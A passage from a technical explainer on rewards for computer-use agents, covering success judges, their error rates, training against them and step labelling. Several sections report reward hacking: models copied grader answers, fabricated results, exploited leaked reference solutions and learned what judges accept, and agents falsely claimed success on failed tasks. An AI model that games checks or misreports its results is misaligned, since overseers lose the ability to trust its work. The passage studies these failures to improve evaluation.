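2. A model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. Only the screenshots that reach a threshold go further.
3. A model reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and returns "success" or "failure".

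WebJudge doesn't use the agent's final message, so an agent can't pass by saying it requested a refund when it didn't. But WebJudge also can't confirm what the agent told the customer.

The researchers tested WebJudge on Online-Mind2Web, their own set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, its verdicts matched human verdicts on 85.7% of attempts, against 78.7% for WebVoyager's evaluator. On AgentRewardBench its precision was 82.0%, close to that of the rules, but Wan and colleagues list its recall as only 47.8%, which means it missed even more successes than the rules did.

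*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system called the Universal Verifier. It first writes a scoring rubric from the task alone, because an earlier version that wrote the rubric and scored the attempt in a single call tended to choose criteria the agent had already met. It then rates every screenshot against every criterion and keeps the most relevant ones for each, so screenshots that show whether "only the bottle is ticked" aren't displaced by those that show "right order". It scores the attempt once from the agent's text and again with the screenshots, which take precedence where the two conflict. Before the final verdict, a separate pass checks for unrequested changes. The whole process takes 65 model calls for a typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

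Rosset and colleagues compared the three judges with human labels on two sets of attempts. Their own annotators labelled 140 attempts, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled 106 from Online-Mind2Web.

| Judge (underlying model) | Failures accepted, in-house set | Failures accepted, outside set | Successes rejected, in-house set | Successes rejected, outside set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
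| WebVoyager's evaluator (GPT-4o) | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's evaluator (GPT-5.2) | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| WebJudge (GPT-5.2) | 7% | 26% | 57% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

The first two columns of figures are false positive rates. Using a stronger underlying model lowered these rates for both older judges, but it also made the judges reject more real successes. The Universal Verifier has the lowest false positive rate on both sets. When the underlying model is the same, the difference has to come from the verifier's design.

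The 8% is a better guide than the 1%, because the researchers refined the verifier on the in-house set. Even 8% allows many mistakes when the agent rarely succeeds, as it did on the outside set. The recall and combined score that Rosset and colleagues report for that set imply that only about six in ten accepted attempts were real successes. A policy at the start of training on hard tasks also produces few successes and many failures that the judge could wrongly accept.

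The human labels are also uncertain, whereas nobody would dispute whether 735 is the right answer to the sum. The Browserbase annotators disagreed with each other about success on 22 of the 106 tasks. When they saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed about one in six of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. One annotator admitted giving too much credit to attempts that looked methodical but ended in the wrong answer. Rosset and colleagues also rechecked 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled as successes and rejected eight of them.

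### Why extra screenshots make judges worse

A judge given the whole attempt should in theory do at least as well as one given only part of it. Wan and colleagues tested this with 123 attempts in which a single screenshot was enough to determine the outcome. They always gave the judge that screenshot, then added either other screenshots from the same attempt or noise images that took up the same amount of input. The judge was an existing design running on a small open model with 8 billion parameters.

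As real screenshots accumulated, the judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 68 to 61. Noise images caused no such fall, so the decline came from the content of the other screenshots rather than the length of the input. Precision dropped from 56% to 45% while recall rose slightly, so the judge became more lenient. The researchers' explanation is that the decisive detail is harder for the model to pick out when it sees everything else at once. For example, a long refund attempt might include a dozen screenshots of the right order, the ticked bottle and the completed form, and only one with a small message that the submission failed.

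The experiment used one small model, but Lù and colleagues found a similar result with GPT-4o mini. Its precision fell from 64.5% with only the final screenshot to 62.1% when they added a structured text version of the same page.

SeekJudge, built by Wan and colleagues, uses separate components to find evidence and to read it. It first turns the attempt into a written timeline, with a short note on each action and what changed. One component reads the timeline, picks a screenshot and writes a specific question about it, and another answers using only that image. They can repeat this for up to eight rounds. On AgentRewardBench, the version with 9 billion parameters had a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 79.2%. It still accepts more failures than the rules do there, but it finds far more of the successes. These figures all come from finished attempts by agents that weren't training against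 the judge. The next section covers what happens when a policy is trained against it.

### Programs can be exploited too

Rule-based rewards are a weaker defence against hacking when an agent can use tools, because it may be able to reach the files or programs that determine its score. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that could be solved honestly but also offered shortcuts. Some models copied answers from files meant for the grader. Others made up results in the right format, because the check examined little else. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

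DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and pretraining, exploited the tasks in only 0.6% of cases. All of their later training differs, so the comparison can't show that R1-Zero's purely rule-based rewards caused the difference. Still, training without learned rewards did not keep R1-Zero from exploiting flawed programs.

More capable models have often, but not always, found more of these flaws. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 attempts that had passed their benchmarks' checks, many of them in software engineering. On one coding benchmark, they confirmed deliberate exploits on 24% of the tasks they compared for Claude Opus 4.7 and 73% for the later Claude Fable 5. The rate then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1, and they confirmed none for GPT-6 Astra. Many of the exploits used reference solutions that the designers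 had accidentally left where the agent could access them. The models ran under different conditions, so the figures describe these runs and not a fixed tendency of each model.

Lù and colleagues measured AgentRewardBench's 83.8% precision for rules on general-purpose models. That figure may not hold for a policy trained against a rule for thousands of updates, because the policy has far more opportunity to find the rule's gaps.

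A developer can usually find and fix a flaw in a checking program, which gives programs one advantage over judges. Thaman cut the exploit rate by 87.7% by restricting what agents could reach and tightening the checks, without lowering the rate of honest success. Luo and colleagues found that blocking one route sometimes left the same answers available by another, so they ran new attempts after each repair and audited the passes again. After the final repairs, none of the new attempts reached the protected answers.

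## Training against a learned success judge

For the refund task on a real shop's website, the outcome reward has to come from a learned success judge. Dropping the process reward model therefore only reduces the learned scores per attempt from 13 (one for each of the 12 actions and one for the outcome) to one. How well a policy can learn from that score depends first on how many of the rewarded attempts actually failed.

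### How many rewarded attempts are failures

Let s be the policy's true success rate on a task, f the judge's false positive rate and r its recall. Out of N attempts, sN succeed, and the judge accepts r·sN of them. The other (1 − s)N fail, and the judge accepts f(1 − s)N of those. The share of rewarded attempts that are false successes is therefore

f(1 − s) / (f(1 − s) + r·s)

With f = 5% and r = 80%, the judge accepts 5% of failures and 80% of successes. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time, 1,000 attempts contain 50 successes and 950 failures. The judge accepts 40 of the successes and about 48 of the failures, so 54% of the rewards go to failures. If the policy succeeds half the time, the same judge accepts 400 successes and 25 failures, so 6% of the rewards go to failures. The table gives this share for other values, with recall fixed at 80%.

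| True success rate | f = 1% | f = 5% | f = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 86% | 96% |
| 5% | 19% | 54% | 83% |
| 20% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 1% | 6% | 20% |

These values are not pessimistic. On outside data, the Universal Verifier from the previous section had a false positive rate of 8% and a recall of 69%. If a policy succeeded 5% of the time, 69% of the verifier's rewards would go to failed attempts.

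In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive the complement of this share and use it to examine when a stricter judge is worthwhile. The number of false successes per real one is (f/r) × (1 − s)/s, so the judge affects it only through f/r. Cutting f from 5% to 4% lowers this number as long as recall stays above 64%. However, a judge that accepts almost nothing leaves the policy with little to learn from.

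The paper's own judge, also called OS-Themis, follows this reasoning. It picks out the milestones of an attempt and checks each one against the screenshots before and after it. Before the verdict, a reviewer looks for missing or lenient milestones. Adding the reviewer raised precision on the paper's benchmark from 85.7% to 92.8% but lowered recall from 88.4% to 82.3%.

### Why errors matter most on hard tasks

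On a hard task, false successes make up more of the rewards, and each one has more influence. Suppose the policy cannot yet complete a refund and attempts one eight times. With an exact check, every advantage is zero and the group does no harm. With a judge whose false positive rate is 5%, the chance of accepting at least one of the eight failures is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. When this happens, the judge usually accepts only one, which then gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest that a group of eight can produce from pass-or-fail rewards. On a task where the policy succeeds half the time, a false success typically shares the reward with about three real ones and gets an advantage of about +1.

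A high share of false successes doesn't by itself make a policy worse. Li and colleagues analyse a simplified policy that can produce only one good attempt or one bad one. They show that the average update is proportional to r − f, the rate at which the judge accepts the good attempt minus the rate at which it accepts the bad one. As long as this difference is positive, training improves the policy on average, and the judge's errors only slow it down. But real policies can fail in many ways, and a judge may accept some kinds of failure far more often than others.

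Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers. This task has an exact check, and the researchers added errors they chose to it.

When the check accepted a random 20% of wrong answers, training took longer but reached about the same accuracy. When it rejected right answers in a certain format, the policy stopped using that format, and again the effect was mainly longer training. Accepting wrong answers with a recognisable feature did lasting damage. In one run, the check accepted any answer close enough to the right one. Its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about update 50, and the policy's accuracy levelled off. In another, the check accepted any response containing the word "python". The policy learned to write code with an invented output, and its accuracy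 fell almost to zero. This kind of collapse could happen even when the false positive rate started very low.

The value of f measured before training is therefore only a starting value. If s rises from 5% to 30% while f stays at 5%, the share of false successes falls from 54% to 13%. But if s rises to 30% and f also rises to 40% because the policy learns what the judge accepts, the share stays at 54%.

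Knowing the judge's error rates helps less than one might hope. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, estimated them on separate labelled tasks and replaced each verdict v, which is 1 or 0, with

(v − f) / (r − f)

The corrected reward averages 1 for a real success and 0 for a failure. A desktop agent was trained against a judge that was given only the final screenshot, using PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network as its baseline. Across three benchmarks, success rates averaged 5.1 percentage points higher with the corrected rewards than with the judge's raw verdicts.

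This correction would have no effect under GRPO if f and r are the same for every attempt in a group, because GRPO's advantages don't change when all the group's rewards are shifted or scaled by the same amount. With either algorithm, the correction can't identify which accepted attempts failed, and the error rates it uses go out of date if the policy starts to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### A judge that trained better agents than the rules

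Wan and colleagues compared learned and rule-based outcome rewards by training the same agents with OSWorld's own rules, SeekJudge, OS-Themis and CUAJudge, which extends the WebJudge design from the previous section.

One model plays all the SeekJudge roles described in the previous section. After gathering evidence, it rates the attempt from 0 to 100 on seven scales, including how much of the task is complete and how reliable the evidence of failure is. For training, a small statistical model combines five of these ratings into one score. It leaves out the two that describe only the task, since they can't distinguish between attempts at the same task. Two failed attempts can therefore earn different rewards, which a pass-or-fail check doesn't allow.

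The reward also has a small step component. SeekJudge puts every action into one of nine classes, worth between −0.15 and +0.15, and the reward is

R = S + 2 × (average step score)

where S is the score for the whole attempt. Because the formula uses the average and not the sum, an agent can't earn more just by taking more actions. GRPO then gives every action in the attempt the same advantage, so this is still one reward per trajectory. A later section covers what happened when the researchers gave actions separate rewards.

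They trained two base models on three parts of OSWorld: the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress, and operating-system tasks. They trained a separate policy for each combination, with 75 updates each. The table shows success on test tasks, averaged over the three parts and over five evaluations during training.

| Training reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | 22.91 | 30.15 |
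| CUAJudge | 24.50 | 25.11 |
| OS-Themis | 22.53 | 25.63 |
| SeekJudge | 27.99 | 31.63 |

On average, the policies trained with SeekJudge scored 3.3 points higher than those trained with rules (standard error 1.15 points), and they were ahead in five of the six combinations. The test also used OSWorld's rules for scoring, which if anything should favour the policies trained on those rules. The rule-trained policies did better on the training tasks, but not on new ones.

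The experiment was small, with 12 to 24 training tasks in each of its three parts, so every task came up 25 to 50 times in a run. The test sets had 23, 23 and 12 tasks, so one task in the smallest set is worth about eight points. The standard error accounts for variation between repeated runs but not for the choice of tasks.

SeekJudge also depended partly on OSWorld's rules, because Wan and colleagues fitted its statistical model on about 1,000 attempts that the rules had labelled. To test how much this mattered, they trained UI-TARS on Impress with a version of SeekJudge fitted on other data. UI-TARS reached 36.5%, compared with 38.8% when trained with the usual version and 30.4% with the rules. When SeekJudge's verdict was reduced to pass or fail, UI-TARS reached 35.9%. In this one setting, then, SeekJudge kept most of its advantage over the rules when either their labels or its finer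 scale was removed.

### Two verdicts on every training attempt

Wan and colleagues also measured how far the policy learned to satisfy the judge without satisfying the rules. During the Qwen3-VL-8B runs, they checked every training attempt for success using both the reward in use and OSWorld's rules. The rules affected training only when they were the reward. The table shows how the two success rates changed over the 75 updates, in percentage points.

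| Training reward | Rise in success according to the reward | Rise in success according to the rules | Unconfirmed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

Learning appeared fastest when measured by CUAJudge, but only about a sixth of that gain also appeared under the rules. CUAJudge's measured success rate was 7.4 points below the rules' rate at the start of training and 17.7 points above it by the end. A developer who watched only the training reward would have picked this run as the best of the four. Of the three judges, OS-Themis had the smallest rise in success rate that was not matched under the rules, but it stayed much stricter than the rules throughout, and the policy improved little.

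OSWorld's rules mark some successes as failures, so part of the unconfirmed rise may be real. But for this to explain all of CUAJudge's 25 points, the rules would need to have become much less accurate on the same tasks within 75 updates. Hacking more likely explains most of the rise, although only a human review of the disputed attempts could settle the question.

CUAJudge's developers had reached the opposite conclusion. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained agents against the judge in three rounds and had people check 96 attempts from each. The judge's precision was 98.0%, then 89.1%, then 95.8%, which they took as a sign that the policy had not found shortcuts.

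The difference may lie in the tasks. Xue and colleagues had a model write 256 new tasks per application for each round, and it broke up tasks that the agent nearly always failed into simpler ones. By the formula above, avoiding very low success rates keeps the share of false successes down. New tasks also give the policy less opportunity to learn what the judge overlooks on any one task. When the researchers reused the first round's tasks throughout, success on Impress fell from 34.2% to 32.6%, but with new tasks it rose to 40.7%. They attributed the decline to overfitting. Repeated rewards for the same false successes could have contributed, but they didn't test for that.

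OS-Themis also did better in its developers' own experiments. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks scored by rules, Li and colleagues used it to train a 4-billion-parameter model. Success rose from 45.3% to 51.3% with 96 training tasks and to 55.6% in a separate run with 1,024. They compared it only with other judges, so these results don't show how it compares with a rule-based reward.

A model can improve at its task and learn to hack the reward in the same run. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports a robotics experiment in which training against a learned reward raised task success by 10.2 points but also raised the rate of wrong-object failures by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own success signal improved success without a significant increase in those failures.

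### A large system with little visible hacking

The best-known report of success with learned judges is ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025). It describes an agent trained partly on research questions and partly on open-ended tasks across 690 websites. For the research questions, GPT-4o compared the agent's answer with a reference answer. The open-ended tasks had no reference answers, so the developers trained UI-TARS-2 itself to judge each attempt from its full text and last five screenshots.

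The developers inspected the rewards by hand and found no substantial signs of hacking. They also tested the judge on 300 human-labelled attempts, and its F1 score was 83.8. They describe its false positive rate as relatively high but give no figure, so the formula can't be applied to their training run.

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's success on two benchmarks with rule-based evaluators, from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld and from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld. But the final model also combined policies trained in other settings, including games scored by programs, so the gains can't all be attributed to the judge. Inspection by hand also measures hacking less directly than having two verdicts on every attempt.

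ByteDance's developers believe their imperfect judge worked because failed attempts often contain many correct steps. When the judge wrongly accepts a failed attempt, it rewards the correct steps along with the mistakes, and the developers believe the benefit of the former outweighs the harm of the latter.

This is plausible early in training. If most attempts at the refund never find the order, then rewarding attempt 5, which did everything right up to step 10 but never submitted the request, teaches the policy something useful. The argument weakens as the policy improves. Once nearly every attempt reaches the form, success depends mainly on whether the agent submits it. A judge that accepts attempts whether or not they submit the form doesn't train the policy to submit it, and the policy no longer needs the reward to learn the earlier steps.

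### Predicting which flaw training will find

A judge may have many flaws that a policy never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict before training which flaw a policy would exploit first. They trained a single 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, not on agent tasks.

They studied 14 kinds of worthless response that judges sometimes accept, such as a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:", or a bare claim that the answer is correct. They call a kind's exposure how often the starting policy produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. With 256 responses per update, a kind that appears in 1.5% of responses and passes the judge 60% of the time earns about 2.3 false rewards per update. The exposures of every kind of failure add up to f(1 − s), the numerator of the formula for false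 successes.

The starting model almost never produced these patterns (19 times in about 175,000 responses), so the researchers planted them in its fine-tuning data at different rates. They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges. The policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 runs, and the first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. Choosing the pattern with the highest false positive rate would have correctly predicted the first one exploited in only six of those runs, and choosing the pattern the policy produced most often would have done so in only two.

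A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. When the researchers compared two judges using the same starting policies, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems but the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge accepted the planted patterns more often. Patching a flaw delayed exploitation only briefly. In two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and the policy began exploiting another one only 10 or 20 updates later than before.

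All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight tries, and none on problems it had solved five to seven times. An accepted exploit got an advantage about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems as on the easier ones, for the same reason that a lone false success gets +2.65 in the refund group.

An agent developer could run the same audit by sampling the starting agent's failures, sorting them by type and measuring how often the judge accepts each type. The audit has not been tested as a predictor of hacking in agents, and their failures are harder to sort than fixed strings. Agents may also need no planted examples. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents claimed success in 45–48% of their failures in some customer-service tests, and that judges appeared to rely on such confident endings.

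### One verdict is still different from many scores

The contrast between a verified outcome and a learned step reward does not hold for an agent without a rule-based evaluator. CUAJudge's 25 unconfirmed points show how quickly a policy can drift from what the judge was meant to measure.

The difference between one reward per attempt and many still applies to agents. A success judge gives only one reward per attempt, so an agent has no reason to add extra actions, as the policy in Gao and colleagues' experiment did with extra lines. The judge's input also includes the end of the attempt, which was not available to the PRM that rewarded "Happy Birthday" in the PURE experiments.

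Requiring every step to pass is also a poor test of whether an attempt succeeded. When Li and colleagues removed the final verdict from OS-Themis and accepted an attempt only if it passed every milestone, recall fell from 82.3% to 5.0%, because most successful attempts included some step that the system marked as failed. A policy trained to make every step pass would be trained to do something that successful agents rarely do.

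A single verdict is also easier to audit than step scores. People can label a few hundred attempts as successes or failures and compare them with the judge's verdicts as training goes on. To audit step scores, they would have to label every action and agree on what makes an action good when the agent can still recover from a bad one. But a single verdict does not solve credit assignment.

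## Defining and labelling the steps of an agent

To reward steps separately, a developer has to know where each step ends and how good it was. DeepSeek's researchers found both hard to determine in long mathematical reasoning. An agent's steps are mostly easy to tell apart, but judging them is still difficult, partly for reasons that don't arise in mathematics.

### A clear boundary, an unclear value

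An agent takes an action, receives a new observation and takes the next action, so the record of the refund is already divided into 12 pieces. Developers still have some choice about the size of a step. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents with software that accepts several actions in a single step. They suspect that Kimi K3 often combined actions this way, because it averaged only 42 steps per task but wrote more text than any other model tested. An agent can't split one click into ten steps the way a reasoning model can split a line, but it can add clicks that do nothing.

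The value of a click is harder to establish. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether an action worked from whether it served the task. The screens before and after an action often show whether it worked, but whether it served the task may become clear only after later actions. In step 3 of the refund, the agent moves to the second page of the order list, and the page opens as it should. Nobody can tell whether this was the right move until the agent finds the order in step 6. Similarly, if the order contains two identical bottles and the shop has already refunded one, ticking that one in step 8 looks correct until the error message appears after step 11.

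Researchers also disagree about what makes a step correct. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for computer-use agents, counts an action as correct if it raises the probability of success and incorrect if it lowers that probability. Opening the wrong order in step 4 would probably count as incorrect, because the agent then has to go back. Wan and colleagues count a step as wrong only if it harms the final result or a later step uses its wrong result. Step 4 is correct by their standard, because the agent recovered.

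*Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation* (2026) is stricter about changes to the task itself. If an agent has ticked the bottle, then ticks a mug and unticks it, the method's teacher model should mark ticking the mug as the first harmful step, even though the form ends up right. A PRM trained on a mixture of these stricter labels and more lenient ones would learn from contradictory examples.

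There are four main ways to produce the labels:

| Method | Input | Output | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimate | Many attempts through the same state, each with a verdict on success | Average reward after the action | Running the attempts | Too few attempts, or a site that can't return to an earlier state |
| Checklist | Task, list of subgoals, current page, action | Degree of completion | Writing lists and running a model | Invented items, undervalued preparation |
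| Prompted judge | Task, history, action, sometimes later screens | Verdict or score for the action | Model calls | Accepting plausible mistakes |
| Reference matching | A successful demonstration | Match or no match | Recording demonstrations | Rejecting valid alternatives |

### Averaging over many attempts

Choudhury runs the policy repeatedly on the same tasks and groups the attempts that reach the same state and take the same action there. If G(s, a) is the set of attempts that take action a in state s, the label is

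Q̂(s, a) = (1/|G(s, a)|) Σ Σ γ^(k−t) rₖ, summed over the attempts in G(s, a) and over k ≥ t

where t is the moment when the attempt takes the action, rₖ is the reward at step k, and γ is the discount factor. If the only reward is a 1 for success at the end and there is no discounting, the label is simply the share of those attempts that succeeded.

Suppose 40 attempts at the refund reach the second page of the order list in the same way. Ten open the right order, and seven of these complete the refund. The other 30 open a wrong order, and six of these recover and complete the refund. Each action's label is the share of attempts that succeed after it, so opening the right order gets 0.7 and opening a wrong one gets 0.2, and nobody has to explain why one is better. The labels also depend on the policy. If the policy learned to recover from a wrong order every time, the two actions would get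 nearly the same label.

Small differences between actions take many attempts to detect. To separate a true success rate of 0.7 from one of 0.6 by two standard errors, a developer needs about 180 attempts through each action. If a success judge with recall r and false positive rate f labels the attempts, an action with a true success rate of p gets an average label of f + (r − f)p. With r = 80% and f = 5%, the differences between actions shrink by a quarter. They can reverse if r or f is higher for attempts that follow the worse action.

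Choudhury collected 10,000 attempts per round of training in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. A state is the whole history of observations and actions, so two attempts share a state only if their histories match exactly. Exact matching works in a text game, where the same command tends to produce the same reply. On a web page, a different advertisement could be enough to make two histories differ. If only one attempt takes a given action in a given state, the action's label is just that attempt's result, which adds no information beyond the outcome reward.

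### When the site cannot go back

The alternative is the usual method from mathematics, which is to run several continuations from a chosen step. This is easy in mathematics because the state is text, which a program can copy. For an agent, the developer has to return the website to the same condition before each continuation. Zhou and colleagues can reset a WebArena site by deleting its container, the self-contained package it runs in, and starting a new one from the original image. But this restores only the starting point. To get back to step 6, *Speculative Rollback Correction* resets the environment, reopens the application and replays every earlier action.

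Running eight continuations after each of the first 11 actions in one 12-action refund would take about 1,050 browser actions, if each replay and its continuation total 12 actions.

On a live site, the developer can't restart the shop's servers. *WebRollback* (2025) returns an agent to an earlier point by reopening the page address recorded there, which undoes a navigation mistake but not a purchase. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) separates temporary state, such as scroll position and open tabs, from persistent state, such as records on the server. Most steps of the refund change only temporary state, but step 11 changes the server's records. If a developer continued eight times from step 10, the first successful submission would create a refund request, and any later continuations would start with that request already on the server.

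WebOperator searches through possible actions while it performs a task. Once it detects a change to persistent state, it treats all earlier states as invalid and continues its search from the current page. Even before such a change, pages may not reload the same way. *OpenWebRL* (2026) lists pop-ups, redirects, changing layouts and defences against bots among the problems of training on live sites. WebOperator therefore replays actions in a separate browser tab, compares each page with a stored copy and abandons the replay if they differ. Dihan and colleagues argue that Monte Carlo tree search, a related method that explores many continuations, is ill-suited to the web because of its random trials and resource-intensive resets.

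*CoMAP* (2026) compares alternative actions from a restored state during an early stage of training. It leaves sites where actions have irreversible effects to future work, and suggests learning on those sites from logs of attempts that ran without restoring earlier states. Such logs show what followed the chosen action, but not what would have followed another.

### Checklists of subgoals

A checklist avoids repeated attempts by measuring how much of the task is complete. In *Web-Shepherd*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM for web agents this way. People wrote tasks for real websites and demonstrated how to complete them, and GPT-4o turned each demonstration into a list of subgoals. The researchers then sampled other actions from several models at each step and labelled up to five of them as rejected. The dataset contains about 40,000 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected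 action.

Web-Shepherd first writes a checklist for a new task. For each action, it then writes feedback and judges every item as "Yes", "No" or "In Progress". If the list has L items, the score is

r(o, a) = (1/L) Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 · P(In Progress)], summed over the items

where o is the current page, a is the action and P is the probability that the model gives to each verdict. Suppose the refund has four items: find the order, select only the bottle, submit the request and inform the customer. When the agent ticks the bottle, the model might be certain of the first item, give the second a 20% chance of "Yes" and an 80% chance of "In Progress", and answer "No" to the rest. The score is then (1 + 0.6 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.4.

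Kim and colleagues tested whether the PRM ranked the demonstrated action above four alternatives at every step of an attempt. The 8-billion-parameter version did so on 85% of attempts at WebArena tasks, against 15% for GPT-4o with a checklist, and on 51% to 61% of attempts at Mind2Web tasks. The WebArena figure needs some caution because all the percentages in that part of the test are multiples of five, which suggests only about 20 attempts. With 69 scored steps, those attempts would average three or four steps each, and longer attempts are harder to judge correctly throughout. A judge that is right on 95% of steps, independently, would get all 12 steps of the refund right only 54% of the time.

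The smaller version of Web-Shepherd, with 3 billion parameters, cost about a tenth as much to run as GPT-4o-mini and a hundredth as much as GPT-4o. The researchers used Web-Shepherd's scores to choose among an agent's proposed actions, but lacked the computing resources to train a policy on them.

Three errors were common in Web-Shepherd. It gave low scores to scrolling that would have revealed the needed information one step later, misread the effects of earlier actions, and invented checklist items that no agent could complete, such as using a filter on a site that has none. Some of the rejected actions in the training data may also be valid, despite filtering. For example, clicking on a search box before typing could be rejected if the person demonstrating typed straight away.

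Wang and colleagues measured separately how well models recognise progress and completion. They divided 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals and had people record, for every step, which subgoal it targeted, whether the subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Annotation took 5 to 20 hours per task. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 94.1% accurate at deciding whether an attempt had completed a subgoal, close to the 95.6% for human reviewers. But it scored 74.7 at deciding whether an individual step made progress, compared with 94.1 for people (on a version of the F1 score that weights both possible answers equally).

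The researchers suspect that judging progress depends more on interpretation. If an agent adds the requested feature to a program but also introduces a bug, a judge can reasonably say that it made progress or that it didn't. Checklists are therefore most reliable at milestones, such as opening the right order, and least reliable for the clicks in between, where an outcome reward also gives the least guidance. Judging with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting cost about $250 in total. The smallest model in the family cost about $15 but scored only 52.8 on progress.

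### Asking a model about each action

A developer can also give a model the task and the history and ask whether an action is good. *PRO-CUA* (2026) does this with actions the agent has proposed but not yet executed. The judge can therefore compare several actions in the same situation without the site having to be reset. But it has to predict what each action will do. If the order list shows only dates and prices, the judge can't tell from the page which order contains the bottle.

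A judge that sees the executed action can use its result, and how much it sees of what follows affects which mistakes it makes. In *CUARewardBench*, Shang and colleagues compare a prompt that shows the attempt up to the current step with one that shows all of it. Seeing the whole attempt made GPT-5 stricter but no more accurate overall. It approved 92.3% of good actions and 38.4% of bad ones with the partial view, and 64.8% of good actions and 14.0% of bad ones with the full view. Its accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.9%.

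Shang and colleagues instead divide the finished attempt into groups of actions that share a subgoal. Steps 1 to 6 of the refund might form one group, "find the order". A model scores each action in the context of its group, scores the group's contribution to the task, and multiplies the two, so an action scores well only if it worked and its group helped. This method reached 81.3% accuracy, compared with 73.7% when the researchers used fixed windows of five screenshots. As in the experiments on success judges, the relevance of the evidence seems to matter more than the amount.

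### Matching a demonstration

Once a demonstration exists, the easiest way to label a step is to compare the agent's action with the demonstrator's. A program checks whether the type of action, its target and any typed text match. This needs no judge, but it treats the demonstrated route as the only correct one. If the demonstrator completes the refund by paging through the order list, the program marks an agent wrong for using the search box.

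*Android in the Wild* (2023), a dataset of phone tasks, enlarges each button's area to 240% of its size when comparing taps. Human reviewers still typically accepted more attempts than the automatic check did, because a task often allows several valid actions. *HalluClear* (2026) describes a related error in which an agent clicks the icon beside a label instead of the label itself, although both clicks have the same effect at different coordinates.

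*GUI-Libra* (2026) uses a choice among three actions to explain why rewarding an agent for matching the demonstration can mislead training. One action is the demonstrated one, one is a valid alternative and one is wrong. Suppose policy A picks each of the two valid actions half the time, while policy B picks the demonstrated action 60% of the time and the wrong one 40% of the time. The reward favours B because B matches the demonstration more often, even though A never makes a mistake.

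Demonstrations also lack reference actions for situations the person never reached. If the person opened the right order immediately, the demonstration doesn't show what an agent should do after opening the wrong one. As *PRO-CUA* points out, matching works only at points on a successful demonstration, so it can't reward the agent for going back.

*OpenCUA* (2025) reduces the problem by having people list several valid actions for each step. Agents that scored higher on these lists also tended to complete more tasks in live tests with a 15-step limit. Matching can therefore be useful for comparing agents, but lists used to train a policy have to include every acceptable route.

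### Why one judge scores 81 and 40

Wan and colleagues built CUAStepBench, a test for success judges and step judges, from 278 attempts in 177 applications. People labelled all 5,634 steps and marked about 500 as wrong. A judge that approved every step would be right about 91% of the time without finding any mistakes, so accuracy is a poor measure here.

The researchers therefore report F1 for the wrong steps. If precision P is the share of flagged steps that are really wrong, and recall R is the share of wrong steps that the judge flags, then

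F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

SeekJudge-9B had a precision of 44.5% and a recall of 33.1%, so its F1 was 38.0. In approximate numbers of steps:

| | Judge flags the step | Judge approves the step |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong step | 165 | 335 |
| Correct step | 205 | 4,930 |

Its accuracy is about 90%, slightly below that of the judge that approves everything. It misses two-thirds of the errors, and more than half of the steps it flags are fine. The strongest configuration Wan and colleagues report, DeepSeek-V4-Pro combined with Gemini 3.0 Flash, reached an F1 of 45.7. They give no human score for the steps, so it isn't clear how high a judge could score.

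Results on *CUARewardBench* look much better, at 77.7% for GPT-5 and 81.3% for the method by Shang and colleagues, but they measure accuracy on 346 key actions, of which 182 were good and 164 bad. *CUARewardBench* selected actions with a large effect on success and mostly left out redundant ones, which are difficult to label reliably. Wan and colleagues did nearly the reverse, keeping attempts whose outcome was hard for their own models to determine.

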